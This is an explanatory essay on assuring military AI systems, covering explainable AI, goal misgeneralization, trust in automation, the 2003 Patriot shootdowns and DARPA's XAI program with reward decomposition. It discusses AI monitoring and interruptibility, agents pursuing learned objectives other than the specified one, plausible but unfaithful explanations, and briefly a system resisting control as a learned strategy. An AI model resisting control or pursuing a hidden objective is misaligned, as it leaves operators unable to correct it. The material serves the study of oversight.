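# Explainable AI for military operators and the assurance of what an AI system is pursuing

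## What does it mean to assure an AI system, and who needs to know what?

AI assurance means establishing, with evidence, what an AI system does and why, so that anyone who decides to rely on it has good reason to. This matters to armed forces because a mistake by a system that recognizes targets or steers an uncrewed aircraft can kill people, and the soldiers who use the system did not build it. Defense institutions have sought assurance largely through explainable AI (XAI), methods that give people reasons for a model's outputs. The main example is the Explainable AI program that DARPA, the research agency of the US defense department, ran from 2017 to 2021. Such explanations are meant for operators, who use or supervise a system during a mission, and for commanders, who decide whether and where to use it. Researchers in AI safety, the technical field that tries to prevent unintended behavior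 in AI systems, have given assurance a broader purpose.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

The problems in that field are commonly divided into specification, robustness and assurance, a scheme from a 2018 post on building safe AI by Ortega, Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. The organizers of *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopted the scheme and defined its terms. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does, both before and during operation. For an uncrewed aircraft, specification includes deciding what counts as a good flight, robustness includes keeping the flight good in a sandstorm, and assurance includes finding out whether the engineers achieved either.

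In the 2018 scheme, assurance consists of monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring includes inspection and interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a current form of monitoring in which a second AI system looks for actions that conflict with the developers' goals and should reject an action or flag it for review when it cannot tell whether the action is safe. Enforcement is the power to act on what monitoring finds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a demanding standard for interruptibility, which is one part of enforcement. It requires that people be able to halt an AI agent safely, redirect it or undo its actions at every stage of a task, and that the agent be unable to disable the controls they use. An off-switch that meets this standard limits the damage when an aircraft turns the wrong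 way, but it does not show why the aircraft turned.

Interpretability deals with the reason, and the ICLR organizers framed it as a question of how people can determine, before deployment, whether a system works as intended when they have no formal specification of what it should do. That is a question for evaluators, the developers, testers and outside auditors who examine a system before or between missions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University kept the three headings in a series of policy briefs but described assurance differently, as establishing that human operators can easily analyze and understand the system. This definition replaces control with ease of understanding. One sentence is limited evidence of a change in meaning, since the CSET briefs use "operator" loosely, sometimes for anyone who inspects a model. Still, defense institutions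 came to read assurance in much the same way, and for them an operator is a particular person with a mission to run.

### Why reading the parameters is not enough

An evaluator with access can read a neural network in full. Toner and Acharya (2022) note in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that looking inside the so-called "black box" is easy, but that it contains rows upon rows of numbers. These numbers are the parameters, the values that training adjusts.

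Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, compare such a network with two systems that people can follow. One is a simplified airplane autopilot made of if-then rules: if the nose drops, lift it; if the plane banks left, roll a little right. After an odd maneuver an engineer can find the rule that fired. The other is a linear model that predicts a salary:

predicted salary = *a* × age + *b* × years of schooling + *c*

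If *b* is 2,000, one more year of school adds 2,000 dollars to the prediction, whoever the person is. Each parameter in this model has a specific meaning. A deep network also multiplies its inputs by parameters, but it passes the results through many layers, each of which mixes the outputs of the one before. A parameter in a middle layer can't be interpreted by itself in this way, because its effect on the output depends on the other parameters, often millions or billions of them, and on the image or sensor reading the network receives.

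An evaluator can therefore calculate exactly what the network will output for a given input without being able to explain why, at least not in a way that applies to other inputs. Running an aircraft's network on a thousand recorded images shows what it does with those images, but doesn't give the evaluator a rule for predicting its output on another image.

### Four things that "objective" can mean

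The missing rule matters most when it concerns what the system is trying to bring about. The word "objective" can mislead here, because people use it for at least four different things.

A commander might order an uncrewed aircraft to follow a convoy to get early warning of an ambush. The aircraft should then keep both the trucks and the road ahead of them in view. Engineers can't give a learning algorithm the commander's intent directly, so they write a reward function, a rule that scores each moment of simulated flight. Theirs might give a point for every second the designated convoy is in the camera frame. This rule is the specified objective, and it already omits part of what the commander wants because it gives no points for keeping the road ahead in view.

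Training then adjusts the parameters until the simulated flights score well. If the designated convoy was also the largest group of vehicles in every simulation, a network that steers toward the largest group would score as well as one that steers toward the designated convoy. Whichever of these the trained network pursues is its learned objective. Finally, the operator assigns a goal for each mission, marking one convoy on the screen in the morning and another in the afternoon. The operator can always read this goal back, having entered it, but the network receives it as another input, and how the network uses it depends on its training.

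The older worry is that what people specify differs from what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses *r*\* for the reward function that represents the designer's real preferences among outcomes, and *r̂* for the proxy that the agent optimizes, which only approximates *r*\*. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) concludes that a written reward function is evidence of what the designer wants, and that an agent should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The engineers who scored the camera frame were probably picturing open desert, where a view of the trucks is also a view of the road.

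Even with a perfect reward function, an agent can learn a different objective from the one specified. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The specified objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but the agent could instead learn an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. The two objectives give identical scores on the training mazes, so the scores cannot be used to tell which one the agent has learned. The agent's behavior can distinguish them in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

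*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of failure in a working system. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changed at random with every episode, much as an aircraft's assigned convoy changes with every mission. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to get the order right, typically on the first try. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. It earned a clearly negative score, when idling or wandering at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a breakdown of ability that anyone watching would notice. The agent behind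 the wrong bot still dodged obstacles and navigated well, but it did so to follow its partner rather than to visit the spheres in the right order, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

This happened in a simulated game. It shows that the gap can occur even when the specification has no faults, but not how often it occurs in fielded military systems.

Researchers disagree over what a learned objective is. Hubinger and colleagues hold that a system has its own objective only if it searches internally among possible outputs or plans and ranks them by a criterion represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no objective of its own because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks may also have no objective in this strict sense. Shah and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a system's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting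 if the system performs the corresponding task well there. The system does not need to represent the goal internally or "desire" it, and its behavior can be consistent with several goals at once.

An aircraft that keeps drifting toward the largest group of vehicles is a problem for its commander under either of these definitions, but they differ in what counts as evidence. Under the strict one, an evaluator looks at the network's internal workings, while under the behavioral one, the evaluator tests the system in settings where the candidate goals lead to different actions.

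### Explanations and their effect on people

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an explanation, which is information a system provides about the cause of an output, from an interpretation, which is the understanding somebody gains from that information. The same explanation may therefore inform an engineer but not a pilot. The field of interpretability is broader than either, since it covers the study of a model's internal workings, whoever the findings are for.

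The terminology is far from settled. Rudner and Toner use "explainability" as a synonym for interpretability, whereas the University of York's guidance on interpretability techniques calls a model transparent if people understand how it works and explainable if they understand why it makes its decisions. Many of the explanations operators see are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them for a finished model. One example is a heat map showing which parts of an image most affected its classification.

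An explanation may change operators' trust in a system, their reliance on it, or both. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) uses the engineers John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behavior of following the system's advice. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, and they can measure reliance with weight of advice, the fraction of the way that a person moves from an initial estimate toward the system's. For example, an operator who judges a vehicle to be 10 kilometers away, sees the system report 20 and settles on 15 has a weight of advice of one half.

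Scharowski and colleagues suspect that confusion between the two measures explains some of the conflicting results on whether transparency raises trust. They cite one experiment that counted how often people followed a machine's prediction and another that used a survey scale, both of which called the result trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a review of such experiments, found that the two measures diverged in several of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect whether a person follows advice. The goal for a military user is therefore both calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, and appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

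All of this concerns the person, not whether the explanation is true of the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The paper gives an invented example of a system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

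If that is possible, better decisions by users cannot prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to grade explanations does not help either, because anyone who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the user as separate standards. It also examines whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable, so how to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and loses something. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice, which depends on who will use it.

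### Who asks what

In work funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, Tomsett and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a system interpretable should say to whom. In one of their scenarios, a machine-learning system has helped to find the target of a kill-or-capture operation. Military analysts operate the system, the mission commander gives or withholds the order to engage, and a tribunal may examine the order afterwards. The commander must also decide beforehand whether to take the system on the mission. This section adds that earlier decision and separates the people who test a system from those who investigate it, which gives four people with different questions: the operator, the commander, the tester and the investigator.

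| Who asks | The question | When | What the answer has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Should I accept this output? | During the mission, under time pressure | One output in the present situation |
| Commander | Should we field this system, and where? | Before the mission | Reliability across the missions planned |
| Evaluator | What will it do in conditions that nobody has tested? | Before or between missions, with more time and access | Behavior beyond the test record, including the learned objective |
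| Investigator | Why did it act as it did? | After the event | One past action, by the model as it then was |

These people need different information. Tomsett and colleagues think that a commander who does not operate the system will gain little from seeing its internal workings and needs good explanations of its outputs. Examiners, their term for testers and investigators together, need both. Investigators also need records, so either the system must store its explanations along with its decisions, or somebody must be able to regenerate the same explanations later, which may require a lot of resources if the model has kept learning since. The target also wants to know how to escape detection, so an explanation that helps the analyst could help the enemy too.

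An evaluator has to judge how a system will behave in conditions that its past performance doesn't cover. Shah and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in a grid world where an agent earned points for apples, lost points to monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents that trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed every monster and then kept gathering shields they no longer needed, so they collected fewer apples. Agents that trained on 100-step episodes had experienced monster-free conditions, and they behaved almost exactly like agents that trained on the full 200 steps. Training on longer episodes fixed the fault, but someone had to think of the missing condition, and an operator watching the first 25 steps would have seen nothing wrong.

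The explanation shown to the operator of the convoy aircraft might be a heat map that highlights the trucks. It may well help the operator decide whether to accept the next turn. Maps from many flights might also give an evaluator a lead, if some of them highlight the wrong trucks. But as long as the designated convoy is also the largest group in view, a map that highlights it doesn't show whether the network is tracking the designated convoy or just the largest group. Defense programs have put much of their effort into explanations for operators, so it matters whether those explanations can also serve evaluators.

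## How did defense institutions come to treat assurance as explanation for operators?

The defense reading of assurance draws on two bodies of research. The older is human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which has examined operators' trust in automation since the 1970s. The other is AI safety research, which DeepMind divided into specification, robustness and assurance in 2018. DARPA had called for explainable AI two years earlier, and analysts writing for national-security readers brought the two bodies of research together in 2021.

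### Why operators follow a machine or ignore it

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described several ways that people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads operators to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Designers often choose an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how often the thing it detects occurs. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tracks on a radar screen are hostile, and that an alarm catches all 10 but also sounds for 1 percent of the others. It will sound about 110 times, and about 100 of those will be false alarms. After a week of this, an operator may well start ignoring it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate tasks without due regard for the effect on human performance, which makes the operator's job a by-product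 of the automation.

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See attribute much of this misuse and disuse to operators' trust in the machine. They cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. According to Lee and See, trust matters most when no procedure fits the situation and operators must decide whether to rely on a machine too complex for them to understand completely.

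They therefore aim for calibrated trust, and they refine the idea with two concepts, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether that trust applies to a particular function or moment or only to the machine as a whole. For example, an operator who trusts a target-recognition system equally at noon and at dusk may be well calibrated on average but still misjudge the system at dusk.

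Some of the experiments that Lee and See review support telling operators how a machine works and fails. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant error, and people who knew about a fault beforehand kept relying on the machine. Other experiments show a risk in using displays to build trust. More realistic images led people to rely more on a system that pointed out targets, and pilots were more likely to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Lee and See therefore tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

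### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See hold that an operator's trust can rest on three kinds of information: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record of reliability. For the aircraft that follows convoys, this would be how often it kept the right trucks in view on earlier flights. Process is how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. For the aircraft, this would be how it picks out the trucks. Purpose is why the designers developed the machine and whether the operator is using it within the range they intended. Here, this would be that engineers built the aircraft to follow a designated convoy across open desert.

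Purpose, the third of these, came from research on trust between people, where it covers a person's motives, such as loyalty or goodwill. Lee and See recognize that this is difficult to apply to automation, which "lacks intentionality", so they look to the intentions of the designers, which the machine embodies. Whether operators can base their trust on purpose then depends largely on whether somebody has told them what the designers intended. Lee and See therefore advise designers to show the machine's purpose, design basis and range of applications in a way that relates to the user's goals. Because people may attribute motives to a machine, especially one that talks, they also warn designers to be careful about encouraging this.

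This made sense for the machines they had in mind, which included autopilots, navigation aids and the controllers of a simulated pasteurization plant. When engineers write the rules that a controller follows, its behavior can depart from their intent because the rules contain a mistake or because it is used in the wrong conditions, and an engineer can look for either. Lee and See suggest that a person could work out the designer's intent by analyzing the internal mechanism. Nobody can do this by reading the parameters of a deep network, and training can give the network an objective that differs from the specified one. The designers can still tell the operator what they intended, but they may not know what objective the network learned.

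### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army units operating Patriot, an air and missile defense system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the campaign, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the most detailed account by an insider. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He explains that in semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is much more cluttered and the system is more likely to mistake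 one kind of object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised leaving the automatic mode off.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles left operators too little time to control each engagement themselves, so they switched to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war confident in that mode, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In Lee and See's terms, the Army had begun to use a machine outside its purpose. Hawley set out the risks in a 1992 paper but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

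The crew shot down the Tornado because Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defense. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only that the crews should prepare. But his batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, its seeker switched on and detected the F-18 instead of a missile.

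According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the general who asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Hawley's account as guidance for the future. CNAS (2017) calls the lessons of Patriot vital for understanding the role of people in increasingly automated weapons. Both accounts treat the shootdowns mainly as misuse, in which operators believed a machine they should have questioned.

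It is less clear that these incidents support giving operators explanations. The first crew might have held fire if the screen had shown why Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile, provided they had time to read it and training that encouraged doubt. The tactical director in the second case didn't know, or had forgotten, what his order would do while the batteries were in automatic mode, and an explanation of how the radar classified the track would not have told him.

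Hawley's remedies are mostly about people and organizations. He thinks users must accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it, crews need long practice on difficult cases, and developers have to change how they build automated systems. He also wants operators to know how the control algorithms determine what the system does, but he expects them to learn this mainly in training. After 2003 the Army taught crews to query the system about its classifications, which is the change closest to an explanation. The Army did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in tests when events depart from the script.

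Hawley's account calls for some caution because it presents him as having been right all along. On training, though, the Army's own board of inquiry agreed with him, criticizing the reliance on "rote drills". The board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that unfair because the board was judging, with hindsight, a crew that did what the Army had trained it to do.

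In the two shootdowns, Patriot was doing its job of destroying threats such as incoming missiles, but with false information about what was in the sky, so nobody had a reason to ask what it was pursuing. An institution that learned about automation from these cases would naturally worry about wrong classifications and about operators who accept them.

### DARPA's call for proposals

That worry is easy to recognize in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the August 10 call for proposals that opened its program. The public notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), states the goal as techniques that let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, subtitled *Designing for appropriate reliance*, has the same goal, though the similar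 wording doesn't prove that DARPA's staff took it from them.

One intended user was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends what to investigate further. In its call, DARPA argued that this analyst has to understand why the algorithm made the recommendation, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016). DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) told bidders that the user knows the subject well but is not an expert in machine learning. DARPA also expected that systems would have to convey how uncertain they were.

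Reasons for a single recommendation belong mainly to process, one of Lee and See's three kinds of information. Information about uncertainty concerns performance, because it helps the analyst judge when the system is more likely to be wrong. Purpose, the third kind, hardly comes up. An analyst who asks why the software flagged a shipment normally assumes that it is looking for smuggling, because somebody built it to do so.

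### How AI safety's terms reached the same readers

DARPA cannot have derived its question from DeepMind's division of AI safety research, which includes assurance, because DARPA's call came first. According to a footnote in CSET's study of research clusters, by Toner and Acharya, DeepMind's post appeared on September 27, 2018, more than two years after the call. Policy analysts recast assurance as explanation for operators only later, when they described it in terms of operators.

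CSET published its main briefs on the subject in 2021, including the overview that defines assurance by how easily human operators can understand an AI system. Rudner and Toner then devoted a brief to interpretability, which they introduce as a means to assurance. The fourth brief in the series calls it simply the one on assurance, so to a reader of the series, interpretability had become the whole of assurance.

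Rudner and Toner expect interpretability to let "human operators" ensure that a system works as intended and to give them an explanation when it does something unexpected. The first is more an evaluator's job than a crew's. Their legal argument also fails to separate operators from other people who need to understand the system. They note that laws and institutions assume a right to ask how somebody reached a decision, for example when a soldier explains his or her actions to a court-martial, and conclude that human operators must be able to interpret systems used in high-stakes settings. But a court-martial takes place after the event, when investigators and judges need the explanation. What the soldier understood at the time also matters, but it is separate from what the court can later find out.

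The brief is more demanding about methods. It describes saliency maps, the heat maps over images mentioned earlier, including one suggesting that a model recognizes a dog by looking at the dog and another suggesting that it recognizes a sailboat partly by the surrounding ocean. Rudner and Toner warn that such maps do not help people understand what might have led to a different outcome. Pictures of what each layer of a network detects do not help an operator judge whether the system is likely to be accurate, fair or reliable. To understand a system fully, they write, people would have to know how the data and the learning algorithm affected training, and whether training under other conditions could have produced a different model. That comes close to asking which of several possible objectives a system has learned. It is also a question for someone with access to the training process, regardless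 of the term the brief uses for its reader. In the meantime, they suggest using simpler, directly interpretable models wherever possible.

Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, define a failure of assurance as a system that people cannot adequately monitor or control during operation. They credit Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind team for the three categories, and they keep control in the definition, which CSET's overview omits. They also explain that ordinary testing falls short because a modern AI system has too many possible situations to test, whereas engineers can test an older automated system exhaustively or analyze it mathematically. Checking a sample of the AI system's decisions may show that it behaves acceptably on average without giving any confidence about extreme cases. If people could determine why the system acts as it does, they could anticipate more of those cases.

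Most of what Arnold and Toner say about assurance, however, concerns operators, and they illustrate it with three invented accidents. In the first, tanker captains have begun to skip the human lookout, and one relies on a vision system that misses debris in the fog. In the second, ambulance dispatchers see software sending patients to only a few hospitals and do nothing, because its odd decisions have always turned out well before. In the third, pilots pull back on the control wheel, but the autopilot softens sudden inputs and the plane crashes. The first two fit Lee and See's category of misuse.

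Arnold and Toner also mention, in half a sentence, that a system might actively resist control as a strategy it learned in training. None of the three accidents illustrates this. The autopilot resists its pilots because its designers built it to smooth out the pilots' commands.

### What changed when the two lines met

The CSET briefs kept the central aim of assurance, which is to find out whether a system works as intended. *AI Accidents* also kept control as an aim. But the briefs' description of who does the checking was narrower, because they used "human operator" loosely and a reader from the armed forces would probably take it to mean the person at the console.

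Questions about a system's goals went under a separate heading, specification. Arnold and Toner define a failure of specification as a system trying to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. DeepMind's scheme had also separated specification from assurance, but the separation matters more once assurance means ease of understanding for operators. Someone still has to check whether a trained system is trying to achieve something other than what was intended, and it isn't clear under either heading who should do this. Toner and Acharya moved slightly further in the same direction in a later study. They searched for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (training systems to learn what their objective should be), with interpretability in the place where DeepMind's scheme had assurance.

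The merger also left out part of human-factors research. CSET's overview calls the question of how to train operators to work with AI systems worthy of attention but outside its scope. Training was central to what Hawley wanted after Patriot. CSET's work did not ignore the subject entirely, since Arnold and Toner list untrained and distracted users among the risk factors for accidents. But a reader who took the definition of assurance from the overview would learn that operators need to understand the machine, but not that Hawley thought this understanding required years of practice.

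The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on the technology, said in 2021 that people should have "justified confidence" in AI systems. This is a stricter standard than "trust", because confidence can match a system's reliability by chance and still lack a justification. The standard doesn't specify who must hold the evidence, so an operator can have justified confidence because an evaluator has assessed the system. In the same period, Margarita Konaev and Husanjot Chahal at CSET focused directly on trust between operators and machines. They addressed gaps in research on trust within human-machine teams and asked how to build trustworthy AI for military missions.

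None of this shows that the US defense department took its view of assurance from CSET, a university think tank. The department's research agency was already funding work on explanations for users before the briefs appeared. The briefs gave readers in Washington terms that let them count that work as assurance in the AI safety sense.

### The case for starting with operators

DARPA had good reasons to begin where it did. Much of the software covered by its call recommended items to an analyst or classified sensor data. Such a classifier has a narrow task. People choose the labels, the model assigns one, and a person decides what to do next. The urgent question is whether the label is right, and the question of what the model is pursuing over time hardly arises. Explanations can help an analyst judge whether a label is right. If a saliency map shows that a model recognizes boats by the water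 around them, the analyst has reason to doubt its label for a boat on a trailer.

Another reason to give operators explanations is that they may have to answer for an engagement, whatever part a machine plays in it, as the Patriot tactical director found when the board recommended his reprimand. It would be unreasonable to hold officers accountable for trusting a system they had no means of judging. US policy required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the term. In practice, he says, developers and users thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet the requirement. Giving that person the reasons behind a classification is at least an attempt to give them real control.

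Hawley's evidence also shows a limit to what such an attempt can achieve, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. The general who wrote to the laboratory described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and an explanation that arrives in that minute gives the operator more to read.

The case for explaining decisions to operators is also weaker for systems that act over longer periods. An aircraft that chooses its own route makes a long series of decisions, and each may look reasonable on the screen even if the aircraft is following the wrong group of vehicles. Its commander remains responsible for the flight and needs to know that someone has checked what the aircraft learned to follow. That person need not be the commander or the operator, just as a pilot responsible for a safe landing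 relies on mechanics to inspect the engine.

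## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program build, and what did it find?

DARPA's program covered both software that recommends items to an analyst and uncrewed aircraft that choose their own actions. It started in May 2017 and ran for four years. Researchers built many kinds of explanation and tested them on thousands of people. Of these, reward decomposition, which breaks down the reward an agent expects from each action, came closest to showing an agent's objective.

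### What DARPA asked for

At a briefing on August 11, 2016, the day after it issued the call, DARPA told bidders that the explanations were for end users who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and need to understand the reasons for them. DARPA condensed these users' needs into six questions for the system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

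None of the six questions is directly about what the system is trying to achieve. The answer to "Why did you do that?" could be a goal, as when a driver says she turned left because she is going to the hospital. But in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) give an example answer that cites evidence instead. The system labels a picture as a cat because the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. David Gunning managed the program for DARPA, and David Aha led its evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory.

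The teams could work in two problem areas. In data analytics, a system searches large collections of images, video and text, and an analyst uses its explanations to decide which results to pursue and which are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated uncrewed aircraft or similar system on a series of missions. The system uses reinforcement learning, adjusting its behavior to earn more reward. It explains its behavior in a review after the mission, and the operator decides which tasks to delegate to it in future. This operator has more time than one who must accept or reject a classification within seconds, and the decision resembles the commander's decision about whether to field a system.

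DARPA proposed five measures of whether an explanation works:

- user satisfaction, from ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is
- the user's mental model, meaning his or her understanding of how the system works
- performance on the task
- appropriate trust and future use
- correctability, meaning whether users can identify and correct the system's errors

The briefing marked correctability as "extra credit". By 2019 it was no longer one of the five measures. Gunning and Aha instead list the "goodness" of the explanation, which researchers judge against set criteria.

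Neither list includes a measure of what the system is pursuing. The closest measure is the user's ability to predict what the system will do, which is part of the mental model. Gunning and Aha specify that this includes predictions in new situations, so in principle a test could reveal whether users think an aircraft follows its designated convoy or the largest group of vehicles. But to score those predictions, the tester would have to fly the aircraft with a larger group beside the convoy, and that flight would expose the fault whatever the users had predicted.

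### Eleven teams and three approaches

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems, after telling bidders to expect budgets of roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year per team. Three teams worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three only on autonomy, and five only on data analytics. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and its partners, studied the psychology of explanation.

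The program assumed that the most accurate methods, such as deep networks, are the hardest to explain. DARPA illustrated this trade-off with a graph labeled "notional", which showed an expected relationship, not measured data. Gunning and Aha describe three approaches meant to make systems easier to explain without losing much accuracy.

Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes and effects, so a user can examine the model itself. The University of Texas at Dallas team used a family of logical and probabilistic models that includes decision trees to recognize what people were doing in cooking videos.

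Deep explanation modifies a deep network so that it learns features people can name or generates an explanation along with its answer. A team at the defense contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then justify the label "bicycle" by reporting that it had detected both.

Model induction takes a finished model, experiments with it and infers a simpler model that approximates its behavior. Charles River Analytics, a research company, combined such experiments with a search inside the network for user-defined concepts. It then systematically included and removed these concepts to model how each one affected the output. The company demonstrated the method on a pedestrian detector and on an agent that played the Atari game Amidar. An evaluator could in principle use it to investigate an objective, for example by defining "largest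 group of vehicles" as a concept and checking whether it affects where an aircraft flies. But the evaluator would first have to suspect that group size matters.

One team, at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), wanted its explanations to communicate a system's goals. Its display divided a simulated uncrewed aircraft's flight path into segments and explained each one. Other tools helped users assess the aircraft's competence and predict how it would perform on a mission. These tools could help an operator decide whether to send the aircraft out again, but when an explanation states a goal, someone still has to check that the aircraft learned that goal.

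### Reward decomposition

The Oregon State University team, led by Alan Fern, studied how an agent weighs different rewards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and reports a test of it on people.

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning choose their actions using Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then continuing to act as it has learned to, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent computes this value for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. If an agent in a simulated air-defense exercise assigns a value of 15 to engaging a target and 10 to waiting, it will engage, but the operator can't tell why from those two numbers.

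Designers often build up a reward function from several parts, or components. In the air-defense exercise, the agent might gain points for destroying the target and lose points for losses on its own side. If R_c is the reward from component *c*, the reward at each step is the sum over all components:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

In ordinary training the agent receives only the total. In reward decomposition it receives each component separately and learns a Q-value for each. Because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, these add up to the overall Q-value:

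Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

This holds only if every component is calculated for the same future behavior. The value for the agent's own losses must therefore be the losses expected while it pursues the total score, which may be much higher than if it acted only to avoid losses.

An operator can now compare two actions component by component:

| Component | Engage | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
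| Destroying the target | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Own losses | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | +5 |

The agent engages because it expects 30 more points from the target, which outweighs the 25 it expects to lose. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this comparison a reward difference explanation and describes a more compact version for users who don't need every component.

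The breakdown lets the operator question a specific estimate. If the operator knows of a second enemy launcher that the agent has not detected, the agent's estimate of expected losses may be too low. If that estimate were −31 instead of −25, engaging would be worth only 9 points and the agent would have waited. The agent adds up these same components when it chooses, so the breakdown reflects how it made the decision, which a post hoc explanation is not guaranteed to do.

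What the method can show about an objective depends on reward components that people choose. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the designer of the explanation splits the reward into meaningful parts before the agent starts learning. The labels on the chart therefore come from the specified objective, regardless of what the agent learns.

Suppose engineers give the convoy aircraft two reward components, "convoy in frame" and "fuel used", and it learns to expect a high "convoy in frame" reward from turning toward the largest group of vehicles. On a real mission, a longer column of civilian trucks passes nearby and the aircraft turns toward it. The chart would show a tall bar labeled "convoy in frame", which the operator could easily take to mean that the aircraft was still following the right trucks. The chart would have no bar for "largest group of vehicles"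 because the engineers never wrote that component.

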